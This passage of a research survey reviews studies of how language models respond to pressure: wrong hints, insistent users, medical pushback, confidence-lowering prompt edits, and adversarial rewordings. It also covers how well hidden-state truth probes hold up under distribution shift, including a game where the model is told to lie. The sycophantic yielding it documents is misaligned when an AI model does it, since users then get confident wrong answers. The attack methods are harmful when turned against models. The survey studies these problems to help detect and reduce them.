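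In another condition, a user claimed to be certain of the hinted answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table compares the two conditions, again with passages that lack the answer. Changes are in percentage points relative to giving no hint.

| Model | Change in abstention, confident earlier answer | Change in abstention, insistent user | Adopted hint, confident earlier answer | Adopted hint, insistent user |
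|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −31.9 | −1.5 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 | 63.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.7 | +21.1 | 37.9% | 18.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 | 88.9% | 92.5% |

Nemotron almost never abstained to begin with, and it adopted the hint nearly every time. In the other three models, the insistent user was much less effective than the model's own apparent earlier answer, and in two of them insistence made abstention more common. This apparent resistance to pressure may be partly an effect of the request, because a model that replies that it can't confirm the claim counts as abstaining, even if it would have answered a neutral question.

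Insistence also caused unnecessary abstentions. When the passages did contain the answer, gpt-oss abstained on 0.4% of questions when given no hint and on 8.3% when the user insisted on the wrong answer.

The insistent user differed from the earlier answer in both speaker and wording. A separate set of runs, in which Qwen3.5 and Nemotron could search for themselves, helps separate the effects of speaker and wording. Pagadala and colleagues gave the models a hint in the same hedged sentence, either from the user or from the model, and found no average difference in how often they adopted it. Qwen3.5 adopted the hint 7 points more often when it came from the user, while Nemotron adopted it 7 points less often.

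Being able to search did not protect the models from wrong hints. A hedged hint raised the share of final answers that matched it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron's searches had not found the page with the answer in any of the 21 cases where its final answer matched the hint. Qwen3.5's searches had found it in eight of its ten such cases, but the model opened the page in only three.

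### Abstaining on medical questions

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, simulated how a patient who doubts a first reply may suggest one diagnosis after another. They tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, removing the correct answer from each question so that the right choice was "None of the above". They then introduced the wrong answers one at a time, and a model passed only if it rejected every one.

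On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, this lowered the average abstention rate by 32.4 percentage points compared with showing all the options at once. The corresponding fall for models defending a correct answer was 16.4 points. The contrast was larger for GPT-5.2 on difficult published cases, where its abstention rate fell by 29.5 points but its accuracy fell by only 2.3.

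Repetition explains part of the fall. A model that rejects each wrong suggestion 90% of the time will reject three in a row only 73% of the time, even if it doesn't become more likely to give in as the conversation goes on. The risk is still real, because a real patient who keeps making wrong suggestions also gives the model more chances to accept one.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models that had chosen "None of the above" were more likely to switch when the next suggestion was the correct answer than when it was another wrong one. Models switched to both at nearly the same rate, which reached 50% in some cases. However, choosing "None of the above" differs from saying "I don't know" because it means rejecting every option, which requires more knowledge.

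#### Removing a fact and adding a way out

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a benchmark that separately varies whether a medical question includes the information needed to answer it and whether it offers an option to abstain. Each question has four versions: the original, the original with an option to abstain, the original without its most important fact, and a version with both changes. A language model chose which fact to remove.

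These results are for AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. The accuracy columns come from the versions without an option to abstain, and the abstention columns from the versions with one.

| Model | Right, full question | Right, fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 36% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 37% | 32% | 24% | 31% |
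| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 43% | 14% | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 43% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the fact lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points, but abstention rose by at most 9 points. GPT-4.1, the most accurate model in the table, never abstained. The prompt somewhat discouraged abstention by stating that exactly one option was correct and instructing the models to do their best to find it. Abstaining also wasn't always the right response. GPT-4.1 still answered 60% of the altered questions correctly, so these questions don't rule out an answer the way the pain transcripts do.

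Worked examples in the prompt had no consistent effect. When the fact was removed, they raised Qwen3 8B's abstention rate from 11% to 29% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 45% to 24%.

Human annotators reviewed a sample of 49 altered questions and judged that abstention was appropriate for 38. The Qwen models examined in this sample abstained on five of those 38 and two of the other 11, for a recall of 13% and a precision of 71%. Abstaining at random would have given a precision of about 78%, because most of the questions called for abstention. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the models could pick the right questions.

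Machcha and colleagues report that adding an option to abstain increased models' uncertainty much more than removing the fact did. However, they measured uncertainty by the number of options in a conformal prediction set, which can grow simply because there is one more option to include. In one setting, GPT-4.1 nano's average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, an increase equal to the one option the researchers had added. At least some of the reported increase is therefore an artefact of the measure.

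### When an objection looks like a withdrawal

Most of these studies depend on a grader to recognise an abstention, which is harder than it sounds when a user pushes back. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) let a model answer a trivia question correctly, had a user object without evidence, and graded the model's next response. The model could keep its answer, switch to a wrong one, or withdraw it without giving another. A withdrawal is an unnecessary abstention, since the first answer was right. Qwen2.5 1.5B withdrew in 1.4% of cases and Llama 3.2 1B in 8.2%.

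That study used one fixed sentence for each type of pushback. The follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, November 2026), used five wordings of each type on eight models and also examined activations. The original sentences produced apparent withdrawals in 0.9% of cases, but three of the new wordings produced them in 25–30%.

The new wordings left out the request to reconsider or double-check. Without it, models often responded to the objection instead of the trivia question. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. The grader recorded this as a withdrawal because the response contained no answer, although the model had not retracted its earlier answer.

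Aamir and Bin Adil graded the apparent withdrawals a second time to separate genuine withdrawals from objections to the pushback. The share that were objections ranged from 50% in Llama 3.2 3B to 99% in Qwen2.5 0.5B. A raw withdrawal rate is therefore only an upper bound on the true rate. Two models with the same raw rate of 28% could have true rates of 14% and 0.3%. After the correction, genuine withdrawals were still roughly ten times as common in Llama models as in Qwen models of similar size.

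Counting a model's objections as withdrawals makes it look too ready to abstain when its first answer was right. On an unanswerable question, it would make the model look safer than it is, because a complaint about the user's wording would pass for a correct abstention. De and Pavuluri reduced this risk by requiring an explicit flag. Pagadala and colleagues found higher abstention with an insistent user, and that result is more likely to be affected by this error.

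Graders make other errors too. When Aamir and Bin Adil checked 200 verdicts by hand, they agreed with 81%, including 26 of the 29 cases that the grader called withdrawals. But 7 of the 12 responses that the grader marked as unclear contained a plainly correct answer, and the study counts unclear responses as withdrawals. The check covered only two of the smallest models.

Simple text matching can fail even more badly. In one of Pagadala and colleagues' tests, a wrong hint seemed to reduce the number of correct answers from 154 out of 400 to zero. But the hint had changed how often the model added a source marker after its answer, and the scoring program rejected any answer with a marker. When the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 answers were correct.

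## Pressure experiments on stated confidence and on correct answers

Pressure can also do harm on questions a model can answer correctly. It can lower the model's stated confidence below a deployer's threshold, so that the deployer discards a correct answer, or it can make the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Attacks that lower stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for prompt changes that lower a model's stated confidence. They attacked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, common misconceptions and multi-step inference questions, then checked the results on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

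Some attacks made small edits to a question that were meant to preserve its meaning. Others added text to the standing instructions, which could affect every later question. The attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%. The table gives averages for two kinds of small edit across both main models, all three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence.

| | Synonym substitutions | Mixed word edits |
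|---|---|---|
| Fall in average confidence | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Questions on which confidence fell | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Average fall on those questions | 18.5 points | 17.6 points |
| Right answers that changed | 22.2% | 42.0% |
| Wrong answers that changed | 34.9% | 74.0% |

The fall in average confidence looks small because confidence did not fall on most questions. When the mixed edits did lower confidence, an answer at 90% would typically drop to about 72%, and a system with a threshold of 80% would discard it. These attacks would make such a system abstain needlessly, whereas the authority prompts in the pain study produced forced answers.

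The effect depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. When GPT-3.5 gave just an answer and a confidence number on the misconception questions, synonym substitutions lowered its average confidence from 94.7% to 94.4%. The average fell from 69.5% to 62.4% when the model had to rate each step of its reasoning first. The smaller drop is little evidence of robustness, since the near-constant confidence was already uninformative before the substitutions.

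The changed answers call for some caution because the mixed edits included deleting and swapping words, which can change a question's meaning. One of the four methods also averaged several randomly sampled answers, so an attacker who kept the lowest result would find some reduction even if the edits had no effect. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

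### How far a disagreement should move a model

A model can be right to lose confidence when someone disagrees with it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models with a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its confidence exactly as probability theory requires.

Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then showed it the choice of a fictional second language model, along with that model's accuracy, which they set between 50% and 100%. They either left Gemma's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". They measured Gemma's confidence from rescaled token probabilities, not from its words.

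If $p$ is the confidence in the first answer and $q$ is the adviser's accuracy, confidence in that answer after a disagreement should be

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)q}.$$

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Confidence should fall to $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, or about 63%, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, confidence would fall 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, and the model would switch answers. Agreement should raise confidence from 80% to 90%, and Gemma's response to agreement was only about 10% too strong.

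Gemma showed the same bias in when it changed its answer. A Bayesian reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reasoner's own confidence. The table gives the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time, again with its first answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayesian reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | 77% |
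| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence at all.

Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden but 21 points too high with it visible. On a very easy task, when the researchers replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying what it saw.

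In an ordinary chat, the earlier answer stays visible, so both biases operate together. When the answer was visible and an adviser disagreed, the biases largely cancelled out, and Gemma's confidence ended only about 9 points too high. Calibration under criticism can therefore look acceptable because two errors offset each other. GPT-4o also showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview tended to keep a visible answer too, but the researchers could not compare its confidence with the Bayesian standard because they had no access to its token probabilities.

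### Right reasoning followed by a wrong answer

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) scored reasoning models' traces (their written chains of reasoning) and final answers separately, since pushback could affect either or both. Each model answered a question and then faced eight rounds of pushback, including expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggested wrong answers, but no new evidence.

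A judge model read only the trace, without the question or the answer key, and named the option that the tested model had reached in it. The researchers then checked both this option and the tested model's final answer against the key. In one case, a user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. In its trace, the model worked through the question again and reached the right option, C, but it answered D.

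The main measure is how often the trace was still right when a right answer first turned wrong. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off:

| Questions | Reasoning | Right answers that later flipped | Trace still right at the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge | off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | on | 17.5% | 50.0% |
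| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects) | off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| School mathematics | on | 4.3% | 32.0% |

On the general-knowledge questions, turning reasoning on raised the number of flips with a right trace from about 23 to 34, while all other flips fell from about 156 to 33. The percentage of flips with a right trace therefore rose mainly because reasoning prevented most of the flips in which the trace was wrong too. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, but these counts suggest a smaller effect.

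The labels seem sound. When GPT-4o independently judged 100 of the mismatched traces, it named the same option as the label in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. There is less evidence from other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons in a separate channel, had high rates of right traces, but these rates are based on only 14 and 17 flips.

The cause of the wrong answer is less clear. The researchers read Qwen's token probabilities just after the trace and found that the right letter was the most probable in 84% of the mismatched cases, with an average probability of 0.82. They infer that something, perhaps the letter the user suggested, overrides the right answer as the model writes it out. Chance may also contribute. A model that samples its answers and gives the right letter a probability of 0.82 will still write a wrong one 18% of the time, and the researchers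 selected the cases where the answer was wrong.

Rewriting the final answer to match the trace made results worse. On general-knowledge questions, it corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to but changed 56% from right to wrong, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The rewritten answer often gave the user's wrong option, which the trace also discussed by then. A mismatch between trace and answer is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, but rewriting the answer to match the trace is not a reliable way to correct it.

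### What makes a model yield

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that benchmarks for it usually fix the number of turns, the wording of the pushback and whether the user names an answer, so they can't show how much each one affects the results. Several experiments from autumn 2026 vary such features one at a time.

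Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on 240 short moral dilemmas. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, so they could subtract the answers that would have changed anyway. One kind of objection stated the opposite verdict, and the other disputed the model's answer without offering a verdict. The table shows how many percentage points more often answers changed with an objection than without one.

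| Model | User states the opposite verdict fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The two kinds of objection produced almost unrelated rankings of ten of the models, with an average correlation of −0.01. Ranking these models by a single sycophancy score would therefore depend largely on which objection the tester chose. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these changes are not necessarily errors.

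Models also yielded more on dilemmas where their own repeated answers had been split. When a user stated the opposite verdict, the effect was about 40 points larger on these dilemmas than on those where a model's answers had all agreed. But split answers were rare, so dilemmas with unanimous answers still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by user opinions. Consistency across samples, a common uncertainty signal, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer when a user disagrees.

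#### An argument, a source and a place in the prompt

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, on questions with known answers. Without advice, the model got about 1% of 300 stable questions wrong. A note that only named a wrong option raised the error rate to 10.9% when it was in the system message and 21.7% when it came after the answer options. With a false argument attached, the note raised the error rate to 40.4% after the options and 67.2% before the question.

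The error rate also depended on the note's source and tone. It was 6.6% with a hedged note from "another participant" placed after the options, and 49.9% with an assertive note from the session organiser in the same place. When the organiser's note included a false argument and came before the question, the rate was 90.0%. Attributing the note to a named professor instead of the organiser made little difference.

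*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that fallacious arguments were no more effective than repetition. Ni's arguments may have worked better because a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote them to be as persuasive as possible. Ni also gave the advice before the model had committed to an answer, and this timing mattered a great deal.

#### An earlier answer in view

In a second experiment, Ni used 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Before giving the advice, Ni either showed the model its earlier reasoning and answer or left them out.

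| Outcome | Earlier answer absent | Earlier answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer lost after a bare wrong note | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Right answer lost after a wrong note with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answer corrected after a bare right note | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answer corrected after a right note with a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Showing the model its earlier answer almost eliminated the damage from a bare wrong note, but it also prevented most of the corrections from a bare right one. Some of those corrections would have happened without advice, because the model also revised fewer answers on its own when it could see the earlier one. After adjusting for this, corrections from a bare right note still fell by about 40 points.

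When the model could see its earlier answer, it responded much more to arguments than to notes without arguments, and it seemed to distinguish true arguments from false ones to some extent. True arguments corrected 71.4% of wrong answers, while false ones overturned 20.5% of right answers, though these rates come from different sets of questions.

The protection was about the same when Ni presented the same text as another participant's solution, so the model was not defending its own work in particular. Huang and Zhang's results also suggest that the quality of the earlier reasoning matters little. In the moral dilemmas, placing a full rationale in the conversation instead of a bare verdict reduced yielding by only 3.1 points on average, and filler of similar length, containing only claims of careful thought, produced much of that reduction.

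#### Room to reason

A short limit on the reply can make a model look incapable of correcting itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open-weight models multiple-choice questions, told them that the answer seemed wrong without giving a reason, and varied how much they could write before answering again. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 questions from the MMLU benchmark:

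| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The longer reply made the model abandon slightly more right answers, but it corrected far more wrong ones. If $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected and $k$ the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by

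$$(1-a)c-ak,$$

so the challenge helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that break-even point is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. The same rates would have hurt a model that started at 90%, because it has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose.

Lee concludes that pushback can help when a model has room to reason. However, the model gave its first answer as a single letter with no written reasoning, and Lee did not test a second attempt without a challenge. Some or all of the gain may come from the chance to reason, which a polite request to think again could also have provided.

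### What protects right answers also protects wrong ones

Most attempts to stop a model from yielding to pressure make it less likely to change any answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between unsupported yielding, where a model drops a right answer though the user has given no new information, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after receiving evidence. Methods that reduce unsupported yielding can also reduce rational updating.

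Lee found the same problem when steering Qwen3-4B's hidden states. The strongest useful setting cut the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Lee then tried steering only when a probe predicted that the first answer was right. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when steering was based on which answers were actually right. The model needs a good estimate of its own correctness to hold firm only when it should. Lee ran these tests on answers without written reasoning, so steering might be more selective when the model can reason first.

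A benchmark that counts only how often a model abandons right answers will favour models that rarely change their answers. In Ni's experiment, such a benchmark would have shown a large gain from keeping the earlier answer visible, but would not have counted the wrong answers that the model then failed to correct. Huang and Zhang found that in arithmetic, where every answer is right or wrong, placing a worked derivation in the conversation can keep a model from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one.

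### Calibration over several turns

If a model gives in to pressure, its confidence should fall along with its accuracy. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration before and after a persuasive message in three older open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, where the Brier score covers all turns.

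| Signal | ECE, first answer | ECE, after persuasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| P(True) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Probe trained on conversations | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

All four untrained signals became less reliable, including those based on token probabilities. The token probabilities were well calibrated at first, so a developer who tested only first answers would not have seen the problem. After persuasion, the model was much too confident for its new accuracy. Across three datasets, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. The problem was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where the ECE rose by about 3 points on average across methods and datasets, compared with about 10 for the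 other two models.

The probe stayed calibrated because the researchers trained it to match accuracy at each turn. Its advantage in ECE overstates its practical value, since its Brier score was only slightly better than that of the token probabilities. The researchers also ended a conversation once the model changed its answer, so later turns include only answers the model had not yet changed and are a poor measure of the effect of lasting pressure.

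Confidence can be poorly calibrated over several turns even when nobody pushes back. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four open-weight models guessed a hidden object or city as helpful clues accumulated, so their confidence should have risen with their accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B on the city game, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 75 points, and stated confidence did not rise steadily as clues arrived. Asking the model whether the clues were sufficient to establish the answer, and using the probability it assigned to "yes" as its confidence, reduced the gap to 35 points. This method also better distinguished a real clue from an extra exchange that carried no information.

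There is little evidence on newer models. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three commercial models to elaborate on their answers over four neutral follow-ups. By the fifth turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had fallen by 3.2 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's and GPT-5.2's had barely changed. Each result is based on 15 questions, and nearly all of Claude's fall came from the five open-ended ones, which have no single right answer. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.06 at the fourth turn to 0.63 at the fifth, which probably reflects the small sample more than a real change.

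### Rewording that elicits errors

Rewording a question can also induce an error without any visible pressure. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for natural rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead a model to a wrong answer. They started from 347 MMLU questions on which every target model had given the right option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation.

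| Model | Original wording | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

The original wording also got 30 attempts, which explains how Llama 3 8B could fail on 63.5% of questions it had supposedly answered correctly. The effect of rewording is the difference between the columns, 18 to 32 points. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano rarely failed on the original wording, but rewording raised their failure rate by at least 20 points in most subjects. The rewordings that caused failures tended to be longer and to use more varied vocabulary.

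A language model checked whether each rewording preserved the meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of its verdicts, and where it had judged two versions equivalent, one agreed only 77% of the time and the other 68%. Some rewordings may therefore have changed the meaning, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller. All the models tested were small or older, and none wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option.

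Liang and colleagues gave the models no way to abstain and did not ask how confident they were. Their search favoured wordings that gave the wrong option a high token probability, so a filter based on that probability would be poorly suited to catching the resulting errors.

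## Internal signals under rewording, new topics and user pushback

A probe on a model's hidden states might catch errors that token probabilities miss, but only if it still works on inputs that differ from its training data. Rewording, a new topic or an insistent user can create such a difference, called a distribution shift, even when nobody is deliberately attacking the probe.

After a shift, a probe can fail because the hidden state no longer contains the information, or because it encodes the information in a form the old probe can't use. To tell the two apart, researchers train a new probe on the new inputs. If the new probe works, the information was still there.

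### Unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the information itself weakens. They altered true and false statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating the statements, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

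For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) all separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simplest dataset in its original wording. The separation weakened as the text became less predictable for the model. The rate of decline was similar for most models, but on a standardised scale where 0 means no decline, the neural-network probe's scores ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested.

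An outdated probe can't explain this decline, because the researchers trained each probe on the altered wording. Typos may explain part of it, since a misspelt name can make a statement hard for anyone to check. But translation also lowered the AUROC, without making the text less predictable. The decline was about as steep on questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark, so a high score on a topic doesn't guarantee a stable internal signal.

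Negation was an exception. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. But when the researchers trained the neural-network probe on negated statements, it did as well on them as on the originals. The information was therefore still present after negation, and the earlier probes had failed to detect it.

### A paraphrase test on retrained models

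*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much sharper fall. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the two copies' hidden states apart. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52–0.59 on 106 reworded ones. Results were similar whether the rewording used synonyms, a new sentence structure, or translation into another language and back.

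A truth probe normally compares right and wrong answers within one model, but this one compares two models. Fine-tuning leaves a trace in the hidden states whatever the training data contain. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00. The direction of that trace was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating honest from dishonest copies, but removing the trace made the main probe's predictions somewhat worse.

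The result is also hard to reconcile with another in the same study. For four of the five models, the original probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on MMLU questions, which differ from the training questions far more than a paraphrase does. A probe that depended only on exact wording should have failed on MMLU too. Some other difference between the two tests, such as the format of the reworded inputs, may have contributed, so rewording probably does not usually reduce a truth probe to near chance.

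### New datasets and tasks

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how their performance changes as the test data become less like the training data. They used question answering and summarisation, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and kept the number of training examples at 1,800.

Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, the analyst discards the answers a signal rates least certain, a few at a time, and tracks the average quality of the rest. A signal that orders the answers perfectly scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. The table gives results for Llama with a small neural-network probe on a middle layer. The short answers come from three question sets, and the long ones from biomedical questions and news summaries.

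| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many datasets, but not the test one | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (probability of the whole answer) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers from Llama, the probe beats the answer's probability only when it was trained on the same dataset. In Gemma it scores lower even then, at 0.58 against 0.64. Variety in the training data seems to matter at least as much as similarity of task, because training on several datasets from a different task gave better results than training on one from the same task. The drop in performance would also make sense if probes partly detect whether a subject is familiar, as Cheang and colleagues argue, since familiarity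 is weak evidence of whether a summary matches its source.

#### Why long answers suffer most

The signal for long answers is weak, at 0.32 against 0.63, and it depends heavily on which grader judges correctness. The main results use AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency. Stacey and colleagues also trained a probe on a language model's verdicts about long answers. When graded with AlignScore, that probe scored −0.08 even on familiar data, compared with 0.39 for a probe trained on AlignScore. A long answer can be partly right, so two graders may disagree about it, and a probe may learn one grader's standard rather than correctness in general.

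When a language model did the grading, the middle-layer probe kept about 42% of its original score on long answers in three of the four shifted settings. The loss is still large, but smaller than it appears from the table. Token probability cannot replace the probe here because it does no better than chance on long answers.

#### Which design choices help

The layer a probe reads and the answer tokens it uses matter little on familiar data but make a large difference on a new task. Averaged over both models, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 on a different task, while one on the last layer scored 0.52 and −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over all the answer tokens instead of using only the last one raised the score on a different task from 0.09 to 0.25, but on familiar data only from 0.57 to 0.58. A developer who tested only on familiar data would therefore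 have little reason to prefer a middle layer or averaging.

More complex probes were no more robust, though purely linear ones could be less robust. Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that relies more on token probability as an input moves further from the training data. On short answers from Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 when the training set included many other datasets. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as token probability alone, so its main benefit there came from not relying on the probe.

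#### Present but unread

The hidden states still contained information about correctness in the new settings. When Stacey and colleagues trained linear probes separately on each kind of data, the probes worked well again. The relationship between hidden states and correctness had changed, so a probe that had learned the old relationship was inaccurate on the new states.

In Haller and colleagues' study, by contrast, newly trained probes also got worse. The two results are compatible because Stacey and colleagues moved between ordinary texts on different topics and tasks, while Haller and colleagues distorted or translated the text itself. A developer can often repair a probe for a new topic by retraining it on newly labelled answers, but badly garbled text may leave less signal for even a new probe to detect.

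### What a probe follows during pushback

A user's objection also changes the input, so the hidden states in the second turn reflect both the objection and the model's first answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a linear probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, then applied it without retraining to the answers the model gave after a follow-up message. In that message, the user asked again, agreed with the first answer, or disputed it and suggested either the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

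The next table shows how four signals performed for Qwen2.5-7B when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%.

| Signal | AUROC, first answer | AUROC, after pushback | ECE, first answer | ECE, after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
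| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The probe and the token probabilities lost most of their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence improved but was still far too low, averaging 10% after the pushback. P(True) kept its ranking. It fell by 0.85 on average when an answer switched from right to wrong, so the model gave in but, when asked, rated its new answer as probably false.

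Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The main evidence comes from questions that the model got wrong both times it was asked. On questions excluded from the probe's training, the probe's average score for these wrong answers rose by 0.32 the second time, while P(True) barely changed.

The probe's score rose when a wrong answer became right and fell when a right one became wrong, as expected of a probe that tracks truth. Its rise on repeated errors could also be due to ordinary distribution shift, if second-turn hidden states differ from first-turn ones in a way that raises the score regardless of correctness. Either way, a deployer who relied on the probe would trust a wrong answer more after asking again and getting the same answer.

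On questions excluded from training, the effect held for Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, for Llama 3 8B, but not reliably for the other four models that Tran checked. Tran had also predicted in advance that the probe would be better than stated confidence at identifying right answers after misleading persuasion, but in the pilot study its advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

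Tran also let the model abstain if it was not confident. The model abstained on 94% of the 81 repeated errors, even though the probe's score had risen on nearly all of them. But it also abstained on 62% of the 114 answers that had been right both times, so nearly half of its abstentions gave up a right answer.

### Truth probes fitted where a model complies

A probe's training labels may not establish what it has learned to detect. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which the prompt sets a secret value to 0 or 1 and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

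Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In every one of them the true value and the prescribed answer are the same, so the labels can't show which one the probe has learned to detect. With rivals the two are always opposite, so for any probe score

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} .$$

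A probe that follows the prescribed answer should therefore have a truth score close to zero. Such a score doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

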